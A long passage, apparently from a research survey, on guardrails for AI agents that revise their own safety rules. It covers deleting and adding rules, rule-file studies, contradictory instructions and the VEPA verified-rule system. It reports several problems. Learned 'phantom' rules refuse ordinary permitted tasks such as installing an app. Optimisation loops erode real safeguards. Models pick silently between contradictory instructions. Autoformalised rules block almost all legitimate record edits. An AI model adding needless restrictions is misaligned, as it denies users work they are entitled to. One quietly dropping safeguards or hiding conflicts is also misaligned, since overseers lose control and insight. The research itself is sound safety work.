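Outside a game, though, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises an agent's safety rules, instructions and tool permissions. Each edit must cite evidence from a record of the agent's actions and pass a check for unsupported restrictions. The system accepts a set of edits only if safety improves and the agent's usefulness doesn't fall. In one example, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, and the agent tried to install one. The benchmark treated this as unsafe, so the system learned to forbid installing apps for users. A company that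 wants its agent to install apps would consider this a rule against a failure that never happened.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the phantom guardrail result and recommends adding a rule only after repeated failures. This would filter out one-off accidents, but it might not have stopped GLM-5.1, which found its imaginary violation in several games at once. LiSA's confidence gate has a similar weakness when many reports share the same mistake.

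### What happens when the loop can delete

Wang and colleagues deliberately made their loop add-only. If it could also delete, removing S would leave the score unchanged. The first acceptance rule would therefore allow the removal but not reward it, and the outcome would depend on whether the model proposed it anyway. In a separate task, models that took a second look at an overgrown set of guards, with no new information, removed the useless one 88% of the time. With an accurate list of what each guard had achieved, they removed it 94% of the time. When the list wrongly showed that a useful guard had achieved nothing, they deleted that guard 96% of the time.

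Deleting a rule can also remove real protection without any visible effect. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied an agent whose notes sometimes contained another user's password. The agent had four written safeguards, two of which could each prevent misuse alone. In every round, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard and kept the deletion if the agent then solved more of 40 tasks. After eight rounds, five of six of these loops had left the agent unprotected. Many of the deletions caused no harm at the time because another safeguard still worked.

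None of the six loops lost protection when removing a safeguard required a statistical test showing a real improvement. This didn't reliably help where safeguards slowed the agent down. In a second simulation, an agent clearing old files had to ask the owner before deleting anything. All six loops stayed protected with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost protection with 40. The safeguard slowed the agent equally in both cases, but the larger test could detect the small gain from dropping it.

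Because So and colleagues planted most of these deletions, the results don't show how often real systems make them. They do show why a score can't separate a useless rule from a backup, since deleting either one changes nothing. A better test removes the other safeguards one at a time and checks whether harm appears. In the email example, R2 would turn out to be a backup, because it still blocks confidential attachments when R1 is gone. R4, the limit on a retired tool, would make no difference whichever rule was missing. The test emails must include a confidential attachment, or R2 and R4 would look equally useless.

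When So and colleagues accepted a deletion only if the agent would stay safe after losing any one of the remaining safeguards, none of their six loops ended unprotected. The check took 30 extra runs per safeguard. They also tried the simpler method of forbidding changes to the safety text, which kept every safeguard in place. In a guardrail, this ban would also preserve phantom rules, the ones written against failures that never happened.

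## Agent rule files: what a longer list of rules does to the model reading it

A phantom rule that blocks nothing can still do harm, because a model has to read it along with the useful ones. Coding agents are convenient for studying this effect because many developers publish the rules they write for them. An agent rule file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a text file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. As in AGrail and LiSA, the model has to read and apply a list of sentences, though the file isn't strictly a guardrail.

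For *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 rule files from GitHub and extracted 42,199 rules. They removed duplicates and short fragments and took at most 200 rules from any one project, which left 25,532. About 65% of these were facts about a single project, such as where it keeps its API key, and only 3% were safety rules. They left the project facts out of their experiments because those facts wouldn't apply to other projects.

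The researchers then tested rules on Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The agent solves a task if its fix passes the project's tests. The researchers ran all 500 tasks three times and kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice, since rules can hardly affect a task that it always or never solves. They then changed only the rule file between runs. Screening and experiments together took over 5,000 runs.

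### Why random rules did as well as curated ones

In the first experiment, the agent attempted the 58 tasks with no rules and with seven different rule files:

| Rule file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Hand-written good practice | 63.8% |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Files for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
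| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| CLAUDE.md files only, in their original format | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the presence of rules matters much more than their content. They suggest that any orderly list of instructions prompts the model to work more carefully, an effect they call context priming. If so, a single sentence such as "follow best practices" might work nearly as well, but they didn't test one.

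A simpler explanation is that the agent happened to do badly in the first run without rules. In the second experiment, it solved 60.3% of the same tasks with no rules. Compared with that, it solved only two more tasks with either the hand-written or the random rules, and it solved fewer with four of the seven files. The main statistical evidence that rules help is that all seven files beat the first no-rule run, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.008) if the comparisons were independent. But they all use the same no-rule run, so a low score there would make every file look better. No single file differed significantly from having no rules.

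### Why 50 rules did no visible harm

In the second experiment, the agent received 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 rules, with three random selections for each size above zero. The success rate stayed between 59% and 67%, and was 66.7% with 50 rules. The choice of rules seemed to matter more than the number. With one rule, the results differed by up to 17 percentage points depending on the rule.

The study used so few tasks that it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Its results make a large drop in performance unlikely, but it could have missed a loss of five or ten points.

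Rules looked more harmful alone than together. The researchers took 17 tasks that the agent normally solved and gave it one of 18 hand-written rules at a time. With each of 14 rules, the agent failed at least two of the tasks, but all 18 together did no obvious damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each rule pushes the agent in a different direction, so the effects partly cancel out.

Chance could explain most of this. When the agent repeated the 17 tasks without any rules, it failed two of them. If every task has that 2-in-17 chance of failing, a rule with no effect would seem to break at least two tasks about 61% of the time, and at least four about 13% of the time. Among 18 such rules, about 11 would seem to break two or more tasks, and two or three would seem to break four or more. The study found 14 and three, so the individual rules may have done little harm that could cancel out.

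### Prohibitions and instructions

To find out which rules helped, the researchers removed one at a time from the set of 18 and ran 35 tasks. With the full set, the agent solved 65.7%. Removing any of 11 rules changed the result by one task at most, but these seven made more difference:

| Rule removed | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | −20.0 points |
| Do not install new dependencies | −8.6 |
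| Do not modify unrelated files | −5.7 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | +8.6 |
| Handle edge cases | +11.4 |
| Read the existing tests | +14.3 |
| Follow the existing code style | +14.3 |

All three rules that helped were prohibitions, and all four that hurt told the agent to do something. Zhang and colleagues explain that a capable agent already knows how to program, so extra duties distract it, whereas a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to make a mistake.

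This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only the refactoring rule had a statistically significant effect, and it wouldn't remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. Four rules had effects above 10 points, which is too few to establish a pattern. The rule against new dependencies helped here but was one of the three worst when it was the agent's only rule. SWE-bench also rewards small fixes, so a rule against unrelated changes has a built-in advantage.

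Some separate evidence suggests that models follow prohibitions more reliably than other rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while doing a harder task. Compliance fell by 2–21%, with the largest drop for requirements due at the end of the answer and almost none for prohibitions.

### Passing the tests without obeying the rules

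All the results so far measure how many tasks agents solved. An agent that ignored all 50 rules could solve as many as one that followed them, and a project's tests wouldn't detect that the agent had copied a password into a log file. The steady success rate suggests that an agent can still do its job with a long list of rules, but it isn't evidence that the agent would follow a particular rule when it applies.

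Following a rule file can even make a coding agent less likely to succeed at its task. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote existing code to match a rule file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A study that counted only passed tests would have scored those 17 runs as failures without showing that the agent had followed the rule file. Measuring obedience requires checking each rule separately, which *Harness-IF* (2026) does for 12 coding agents, using their logs and the files they changed.

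### How many rules a model can follow at once

Other researchers have directly measured how well models follow instructions, mostly with writing tasks. For *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Models were more likely to miss words late in the list, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. Newer models do far better. When the software vendor Arize reran the test in 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words from lists of up to 5,000.

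Including a word is an easy rule, because it leaves most of the report free. Current models still have trouble when the rules are more varied. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules set things like the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the others required or banned particular words. These are the shares of essays that obeyed every rule, for three of the models:

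| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

This collapse can happen even if the model gets little worse at any one rule. If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all k rules with probability p^k. At 95% per rule, the chance of following every rule is about 60% for 10 rules and 8% for 50.

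*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules and found that their failures on different rules were nearly independent. The rules were hard, such as avoiding a certain letter throughout. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, followed every rule less than half the time once it had seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Average compliance with a single rule also fell by about 8%, in relative terms, for each rule added. Having the model plan its answer first made no difference. Letting it correct itself or try five times allowed only one or two more rules before the same drop.

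A guardrail needs the model to apply the one or two rules relevant to a particular email, however many others surround them, and rarely needs perfect compliance with the whole list. The closest test is *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on writing documents with up to 80 rules, each applying to one section. GPT-5.5 scored an average of 0.96 out of 1, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. Adding rules elsewhere in the document barely affected how well the strongest models handled a given section. GPT-5.5's score fell by about 1.5% per step, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. When every rule applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Fable 5 scored 0.65, despite there being far fewer rules.

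By analogy, a strong model may find 50 guardrail rules that each name one tool easier than 10 that apply to everything the agent does. The analogy is imperfect because these models had to write text that satisfied rules, while a guardrail has to judge whether an action breaks one. Judging isn't necessarily easier. Kutomanov cites a 2025 study in which models wrote answers under ten rules. A model acting as judge found that 65.7% of the answers obeyed all ten, but a program that checked exactly found that only 21.3% did. A guardrail model that was equally lenient would let many violations through.

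### What models do with contradictory rules

A longer list is also more likely to contain a contradiction. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built 1,080 scenarios with instructions that can't all be followed, such as two different places to save the same file. They kept the wording the same but varied the order of the instructions and how the model received them. A program scored almost 1.9 million replies from fourteen open-weight models with up to 122 billion parameters.

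When two contradictory lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies where they followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

This is a problem for an add-only loop that puts each new rule at the bottom of a file, because if an administrator adds a correction but leaves the old rule above it, these models would usually follow the old rule. In the email example, the order of R1 and R3 would probably decide whether the auditor got the confidential ledger. This resembles first match, except that nobody chose it and it doesn't happen every time. The experiment used short instructions and no closed models, so the percentages may differ for a long rule file read by Claude or GPT.

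Putting the operator's rule in the system message, where developers normally place standing instructions, didn't reliably protect it. When a later instruction contradicted the rule, the Qwen 3 models followed the rule only 6% to 17% of the time, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it 63% and 76% of the time. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar spread across models. The models it tested followed each instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone, but when the system's instruction and the user's conflicted, they followed the system's between 10% and 96% of the time.

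Numbering the rules by priority helped, especially when the model reasoned before answering. Qwen3.5-122B followed the stated priorities in 95% of its clear choices with reasoning and 76% without. But no model reliably reached 95% when Laddha and colleagues also counted replies that followed neither instruction.

At most 2.9% of replies in that study flagged the contradiction or hedged. In *VCIFBench* (2026), which gave models impossible instructions about videos, 60 of 1,000 responses pointed out the problem. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received contradictory requirements for a travel booking, picked a cabin class and completed the booking without comment.

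Models can often recognise a contradiction when asked. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas of equal rank. When asked whether the two were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses. When given an ordinary task, they described the personas as incompatible in only 7% of responses and mentioned no tension in half. An administrator who waits for the guardrail to report conflicts will therefore miss many that the same model could have found in a separate review.

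Some rules interfere with each other without contradicting each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs from a set of 22 writing rules. In fifteen pairs, the two rules could not both be followed, often because one required the whole answer to be in JSON, a strict data format. In roughly a tenth of the other pairs, models could have followed both rules but failed to do so far more often than their results on each rule alone would predict.

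They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite long lists by merging overlapping rules, grouping similar ones and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. With the rewritten lists, the share of rules that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points, but Sonnet's share did not change significantly. Tidying a rule set may therefore help the small, cheap models that many guardrails use more than it helps the strongest ones.

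### Tokens and delay

A rule file adds tokens to every session, whether or not its rules apply. The private collection of rules that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked reached 17,366 words, or about 23,000 tokens. If a guardrail read a list that long before each of 1,000 actions a day, it would process about 23 million tokens of rules daily.

Rules can also make the agent do more work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested instruction files on coding tasks. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the files led to more tool calls and higher costs without a clear gain in success. Other results on cost are mixed, and one study found that rule files reduced running time. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), an agent given a public rule file succeeded about 50% of the time, the same as with no rules, but wrote about 40% more code and cost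 more to run.

The delay depends on the model. In the 2025 word-inclusion test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 26 seconds with 10 words and 220 seconds with 250, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered without lengthy reasoning, went from 9.3 to only 10.5 seconds. A guardrail that gives a one-word verdict would avoid the time spent writing a report, but not the time spent reading the rules or reasoning about them. Epoch AI measured how long newer models take to begin answering and found that the delay grew roughly in proportion to prompt length for Claude Sonnet 5, and faster than that for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol.

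Writing a rule file in plain text is an easy way to save tokens. In Eliav's tests, the same facts took 26% more tokens with Markdown headings and bullets than as plain text, and 37% more as a table. None of these formats reliably made models follow more rules.

### Fetching only the relevant rules

A guardrail can keep a large rule set and still give the model a short list, as LiSA does by searching for the few most relevant rules. This saves tokens and time, but the search may leave out the rule that matters.

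Whether retrieval is worthwhile depends on how often the search finds the right rule. Suppose it finds the rule with probability r, and the model follows the rule with probability s in a short list and l in the full list. Retrieval then improves compliance only if r × s is greater than l, so r has to exceed l/s. In Anand and Chattaraj's tests, GPT-5-mini followed 84.5% of rules in lists of 5 and 20% in lists of 20, which gives a threshold of 24%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed 82.7% and 60.4%, the threshold is 73%. Some of that decline came from impossible combinations, so the real thresholds are probably higher. When a strong model has rules that each concern one situation, the full list does little harm, so the search has to be almost perfect. GPT-5.5's scores on Goldstein and colleagues' shorter documents fell only from 0.97 with the fewest rules to 0.93 with the most, a threshold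 of about 96%.

Retrieval can also separate a rule from its exception. If the search finds R1 but not R3, the guardrail blocks the ledger, and if it finds R3 but not R1, the ledger goes out. Either way, the model receives only one of the two rules, so it can't report the contradiction. The search may also get worse as rules accumulate. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on what they call library drift, in which an agent's growing collection of skills makes it harder to find the right one, even if each skill is harmless. So even a guardrail with good retrieval needs someone to remove duplicates and stale rules.

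Leaving the agent to look up the rules is even riskier. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study of agents contributing to open-source projects that had separate policies on AI-written code. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

It is safer to load the most important prohibitions every time and select the rest by a fact that ordinary code can check, such as which tool the agent is about to use. A rule filed under "send email" would then always be present when the agent sends an email, whatever the message says. Executable rules don't have to go through the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into checks outside the model. Agents complied 88.3% of the time with those checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

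## VEPA: checking each new rule for contradictions before it takes effect

A check that runs outside the model applies its rule every time, even if the rule is bad or contradicts another one. VEPA, the guardrail that Nguyen and colleagues developed, therefore checks its rules before using them. A language model proposes rule changes, and ordinary program code rejects any change that would make two rules contradict each other. VEPA does not use a new rule that passes this check to decide cases until enough past cases support it.

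### From an email to a decision

VEPA's rules test a fixed set of fields instead of text. The fields describe who is acting, the action, the data, the recipient, the purpose, the authorisation, the context and the tool. Each field takes its value from a list written in advance. A small language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main tests) reads the agent's proposed action and fills in the fields, writing "unknown" where it finds no evidence.

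A rule has one or more conditions and a decision to allow or refuse an action when all of them hold. Each condition requires a field's value to be inside or outside a certain set. R1 from the email example would read "refuse if the data's sensitivity is in {confidential} and the recipient's affiliation is in {external}". If no rule in force covers an action, VEPA makes no decision and can pass the action to a language model.

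### How VEPA changes its rules

After each batch of actions, VEPA receives the right answers for some of them. It separates the cases that its rules got wrong or left undecided from those they got right. It then repeats these steps up to 30 times:

1. VEPA picks a set of rules to start from, which at first is the current set.
2. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads those rules, the mistakes and some correct decisions that it should preserve. It proposes edits, which can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge rules that have the same decision.
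3. The checker rejects the new set if a rule uses a field or value that isn't on the lists, or if two rules conflict. For a conflict, it gives the model an example of a case that both rules cover.
4. VEPA scores an accepted set on how many mistakes it repairs and how many correct decisions it preserves.
5. The set becomes a possible starting point for later edits unless another set is at least as good on both scores and better on one. VEPA favours sets that behave differently from the rest, so that it doesn't keep refining near copies.

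Nguyen and colleagues define a conflict between two rules r and r′, with decisions d(r) and d(r′), as follows:

d(r) ≠ d(r′) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

Two rules contradict each other if their decisions differ and at least one possible case falls within both scopes, even if no such case has ever occurred. A regression here is any known case that the old rule set decided correctly and the new set gets wrong or leaves undecided.

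VEPA rejects any rule set that contains a conflict, but a regression only lowers a set's score. Each remaining set gets two F1 scores, F on the earlier mistakes and K on the decisions that were already correct. VEPA picks the set with the largest min(F, K). If three sets have (F, K) scores of (0.90, 0.60), (0.75, 0.85) and (0.50, 0.98), VEPA picks the second, because its lower score, 0.75, beats the others' 0.60 and 0.50.

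This max-min rule avoids sets that repair mistakes by breaking everything else, but it can cause unnecessary regressions. It ranks a set that scores 0.80 on both measures above one that scores 0.75 on repairs and breaks nothing. The rule is also biased towards change. The mistakes are by definition cases the old set failed, so the old set always scores zero on repairs, and VEPA will replace it with almost any set that repairs something, even if the reported mistakes were false.

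### Testing R1 and R3 for overlap

R1 refuses to send confidential data to outsiders, and R3 allows anything addressed to the company's auditor. If the fields include the recipient's role, the checker can compare the two rules one field at a time. A rule that doesn't mention a field accepts any value in it.

| Field | R1 (refuse) accepts | R3 (allow) accepts | Values in common |
|---|---|---|---|
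| Sensitivity of the data | confidential | any | confidential |
| Recipient's affiliation | external | any | external |
| Recipient's role | any | auditor | auditor |

The two rules share a value in every row, so one email can meet both rules' conditions. If even one row had no shared value, the rules could never apply together. The checker rejects the set and returns an example of an email that meets both, a confidential message to an external auditor.

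Comparing pairs is enough here because VEPA's rules lead straight to a decision, without the chains of rules found in DISPLAN.

To resolve the conflict, the model has to rewrite one rule so that the two no longer overlap in at least one row. If the auditor may receive confidential data, R1 needs the extra condition "role is not auditor". If not, R3 needs "sensitivity is not confidential". The checker accepts either version, so the choice depends on how each scores on the labelled cases. If nobody has yet labelled a confidential email to the auditor, both versions may score the same, and a question of company policy would then depend on which version the model happened to propose.

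The value "unknown" needs care in both versions. VEPA treats it as an ordinary value, so an email of unknown sensitivity meets the condition "not confidential", and R3 would allow it to be sent. To prevent this, the model has to write "neither confidential nor unknown". Excluding "unknown" in R1 would have the opposite effect, because R1 would no longer stop confidential data from going to an outsider whose role is unknown. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that avoids this problem by refusing an action when a relevant rule needs information that is missing.

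R3 also conflicts with the other three rules, since they all refuse some email that could be addressed to the auditor. If an administrator added an exception for the auditor to R1 but forgot R2, the similar rule about attachments, VEPA would reject the edit and give an email sending the auditor a confidential attachment as an example of the conflict. VEPA would also flag R4, the rule for the retired bulk-mail tool, if someone removed the tool from the list of allowed values. But Nguyen and colleagues assume that these lists stay fixed while the guardrail is in use.

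### Why exceptions make conditions longer

Because VEPA bans conflicts, policy writers can't use the common pattern of a general rule with a narrower exception that overrides it. With ripple-down rules, an expert could add the auditor as an exception to R1 without changing R1's conditions. In VEPA, R1's conditions have to exclude everyone the rule doesn't apply to, including the company's lawyers and bank if they also need confidential data.

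*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) includes such a list. One rule in the list stops agents that can read a database from sending external email but exempts four departments: security, customer success, finance, and data and analytics. Each exemption has a separate reason in the company's written policy, such as sending renewal proposals to customers.

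Some exceptions also increase the number of rules. Suppose the auditor may receive confidential data only for the annual audit. R1 must then refuse confidential data to outsiders unless the role is auditor and the purpose is the audit. A VEPA rule can only list conditions that must all hold, so it can't express "not both". The model has to split R1 in two:

- Refuse to send confidential data to outsiders whose role is not auditor.
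- Refuse to send confidential data to outsiders for any purpose except the audit.

An exception with three such conditions would turn R1 into three rules. Readers would have to work out that together they make one rule with one exception.

Other guardrails let rules overlap and give prohibitions priority. *Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks its "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules. In LEANGUARD, an action needs at least one permission, must meet every requirement that applies and must not match any prohibition. Both systems would accept R1 and R3 as written and block the confidential ledger. This saves rewriting when a prohibition limits a broad permission, but whoever wrote R3 might not realise that it has no effect on confidential data. An exception to a prohibition still has to be written into the prohibition itself, as in VEPA. But Progent's conditions can use "or" and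 "not", so R1 could remain a single rule.

### How a rule gains and loses authority

An accepted rule may still be wrong, so VEPA enforces it only after it passes an evidence gate similar to LiSA's. The gate estimates the rule's error rate from the labelled cases the rule covers and requires the median estimate to be at most 5%. A rule needs 13 supporting cases if it has no contradictions, about 32 if it has one, and about 51 if it has two. If the model rewrites a rule, VEPA recounts using all the stored cases the new version covers.

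Using the median makes this a lenient test. By the same formula, a rule with 13 supporting cases and no contradictions still has a 49% chance of an error rate above 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 supporting cases. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could take effect quickly when reports are scarce.

They also acknowledge that the evidence for a rule may look stronger than it is, because it includes the cases the model used to write the rule. R5, which blocks all mail to one free-mail provider, would pass if 13 harmful emails had gone to that provider and nobody had labelled a harmless email sent there. Counting only reports that arrive after the model writes the rule would be safer but slower.

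The 13 cases could also be nearly identical. *EvoBelief* (2026), a paper on agents that learn how their surroundings work, requires more varied evidence. If one batch of a compound decomposes at 90 °C, the agent can't use that as a rule for heating until the result holds again in a later episode with a different batch.

A rule with 170 supporting cases would lose its authority after nine contradictions in VEPA, compared with more than 100 in LiSA.

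Replacing the rule can take much longer. Suppose 40 labelled emails support a rule that lets the auditor receive confidential data, and the company then withdraws that permission. The second contradiction removes the old rule's authority. But a new rule that refuses such emails starts with the 40 old ones as contradictions, so under the formula it needs about 770 supporting cases to take effect. Until then, the fallback model has to decide, unless someone relabels the old emails. Ripple-down rules have the same problem with outdated stored cases.

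When a rule loses its authority, VEPA keeps it in the verified set and can continue to collect evidence on it. The conflict check still includes the rule, so the model has to delete or narrow it before adding a rule with the opposite decision. EvoBelief also keeps the evidence for a demoted rule, and retires the rule only when repeated counterexamples have left it with no support. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a system that never deletes a rule. It makes a rule inactive when the rule stops working, but keeps a log of when the rule helped or hurt.

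Progent requires approval for a change only if it loosens the rules, regardless of the evidence for it. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks whether the new rules would allow any action that the old ones blocked. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Only 6% of updates needed approval in Progent's tests. This makes sense for Progent because it writes new rules for each task, but in a permanent rule set it would admit without review R5 and any other rule that causes needless refusals.

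### What the tests found

Nguyen and colleagues used 3,293 recorded cases from three benchmarks, covering risks such as data theft, unsafe changes to systems and misleading tools. VEPA started with no rules. In each round it judged new cases and then received the right answers for half of them. The researchers repeated each test with the cases in five random orders.

By the final round, VEPA's rules covered about 80% of new cases on one benchmark, 88% on another and 89% on the third. The F1 scores in the next table come from a mixture of all three benchmarks and include only cases that VEPA's rules covered. The last column shows the scores when the researchers reversed 10% of the answers that the systems learned from.

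| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | 10 rounds, 10% of answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

VEPA led throughout, but its lead after 30 rounds is uncertain because scores at that point typically varied by 0.06 or 0.07 depending on the order of the cases. LiSA and AGrail levelled off and didn't collapse, even though neither can prove that its plain-language rules are consistent. The right answers never changed during these tests, so none of the systems had to deal with stale rules.

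Scoring only the cases that VEPA covers could favour it, because its rules take effect only where earlier cases mostly agreed. A fairer test included every case and used a language model for those that VEPA's rules didn't cover. This combination beat the other systems in every round after the first.

The scores also suggest that the evidence gate is too optimistic. On the benchmark about misleading tools, VEPA's F1 on covered cases was 0.76, 0.09 ahead of the nearest rival. F1 doesn't measure the error rate directly, but the benchmark has about as many safe cases as unsafe ones, so roughly a quarter of VEPA's decisions were wrong unless the covered cases were very unbalanced. The gate was supposed to admit only rules with an estimated error rate of 5% or less. Its estimate counts the cases that the model used to write each rule, which probably explains some of the difference.

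The gate should also have trouble when 10% of the answers are false. Even a perfect rule would then appear wrong about 10% of the time, above the 5% limit, so it would tend to lose its authority as evidence built up. VEPA would cover fewer cases, but an F1 score calculated only on covered cases wouldn't show this. In another test, the false answers all concerned one type of attack, as they might if an attacker were filing the reports. VEPA scored 0.83 and the closest competing method scored 0.81.

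Nguyen and colleagues also tested two older methods that learn rules without a language model. RIPPER, from 1995, builds a new set of rules from all the labelled cases each time, while a Hoeffding tree updates its rules as cases arrive. Both used the same fields as VEPA, and a language model had filled in those fields.

| | F1 with 5% of cases labelled | F1 with 50% labelled | Correct decisions that updates made wrong |
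|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.62 | 0.76 | 6.6% |
| RIPPER | 0.74 | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.73 | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| LiSA | 0.74 | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| VEPA | 0.79 | 0.86 | 3.8% |

RIPPER was about as accurate as LiSA, so a 30-year-old algorithm can apparently do much of the learning once a language model has turned each case into fields. But RIPPER also broke the most decisions that had been correct. VEPA broke the fewest, probably because it starts from its existing rules and scores each edit for regressions.

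The researchers removed or simplified parts of VEPA one at a time to see which mattered. F1 fell by 0.13 without the checker, by 0.04 with a simpler search and by 0.03 without the evidence gate. The checker rejects both malformed and conflicting rules, so the 0.13 drop doesn't measure the effect of rejecting conflicting rules alone. The test counted every undecided case as an error, which favoured the version without the gate because more of its rules were in force.

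VEPA adds less delay than AGrail or LiSA. Testing an action against 1,000 of its rules in sequence would take only about a quarter of a second. Most of the delay comes from the language model that fills in the fields, and cases that no rule covers need a second call to a model.

### Faults that remain in a conflict-free set

The checker doesn't guarantee that the language model fills in the fields correctly. If the model marks the confidential ledger as public, R1 doesn't apply. An attacker could try to cause such an error with misleading text. LEANGUARD reduces this risk by taking facts from the company's records, so a note claiming that a customer has approved a payment doesn't count as approval. VEPA could similarly look up a recipient's affiliation in a staff directory.

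The fixed fields also limit what VEPA can learn. If no field records whether an email contains salary details, VEPA can't write a rule about them. The model is instructed to report when the fields can't separate two cases with opposite answers, but a person has to add the missing field.

A rule can also be unusable without contradicting another rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn customer-service policies into executable rules. Before repairs, 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop could not work as written. One blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. A conflict check wouldn't find this, because the rule contradicts no other rule. NOMOS checks for such loops, but only within a single rule, so it misses two rules that each block the tool the other one needs.

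Other faults appear only when the rules are applied to real cases. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when the company wants agents to request it. The rule passed the structural checks, but when Yu and colleagues tested it on successful past conversations, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. VEPA's regression score could catch the same mistake if the labelled cases included legitimate payment requests.

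*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) shows that a rule set without contradictions can still be very restrictive. A model wrote rules in the Cedar language from a medical policy, and a checker returned any contradictory or meaningless ones for correction. When the researchers replayed three sets of recorded medical tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules cover more of the policy than an earlier handwritten set did. Many of the refusals may be correct, because the policy requires confirmation before every change, but an agent that never asked for confirmation could hardly do its job. Checking a policy's logic also can't determine whether the policy matches what the organisation intended, as *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would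 Be Necessary* (2026) points out.

VEPA's checker doesn't reject redundant rules either. The model may merge or delete them, but nothing in the scores rewards a smaller set. R1 and R2 give the same decision, so both can stay in the set indefinitely. The same is true of two versions of a rule that permits something.

Checking for subsumption would take little extra work. R1 makes R2 unnecessary if, in every field, R1 accepts all the values that R2 accepts. The program could use the same table it uses to find conflicts and look for containment instead of overlap. FORGE, a system first described in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), already offers checks for redundancy and subsumption.

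Without such a check, VEPA's rule set can keep growing. In the mixed test, the number of verified rules rose steadily, and the gap between verified rules and those in force widened. The inactive rules don't slow decisions, but the model has to read the whole verified set each time it proposes an edit, which can happen 30 times in one update.
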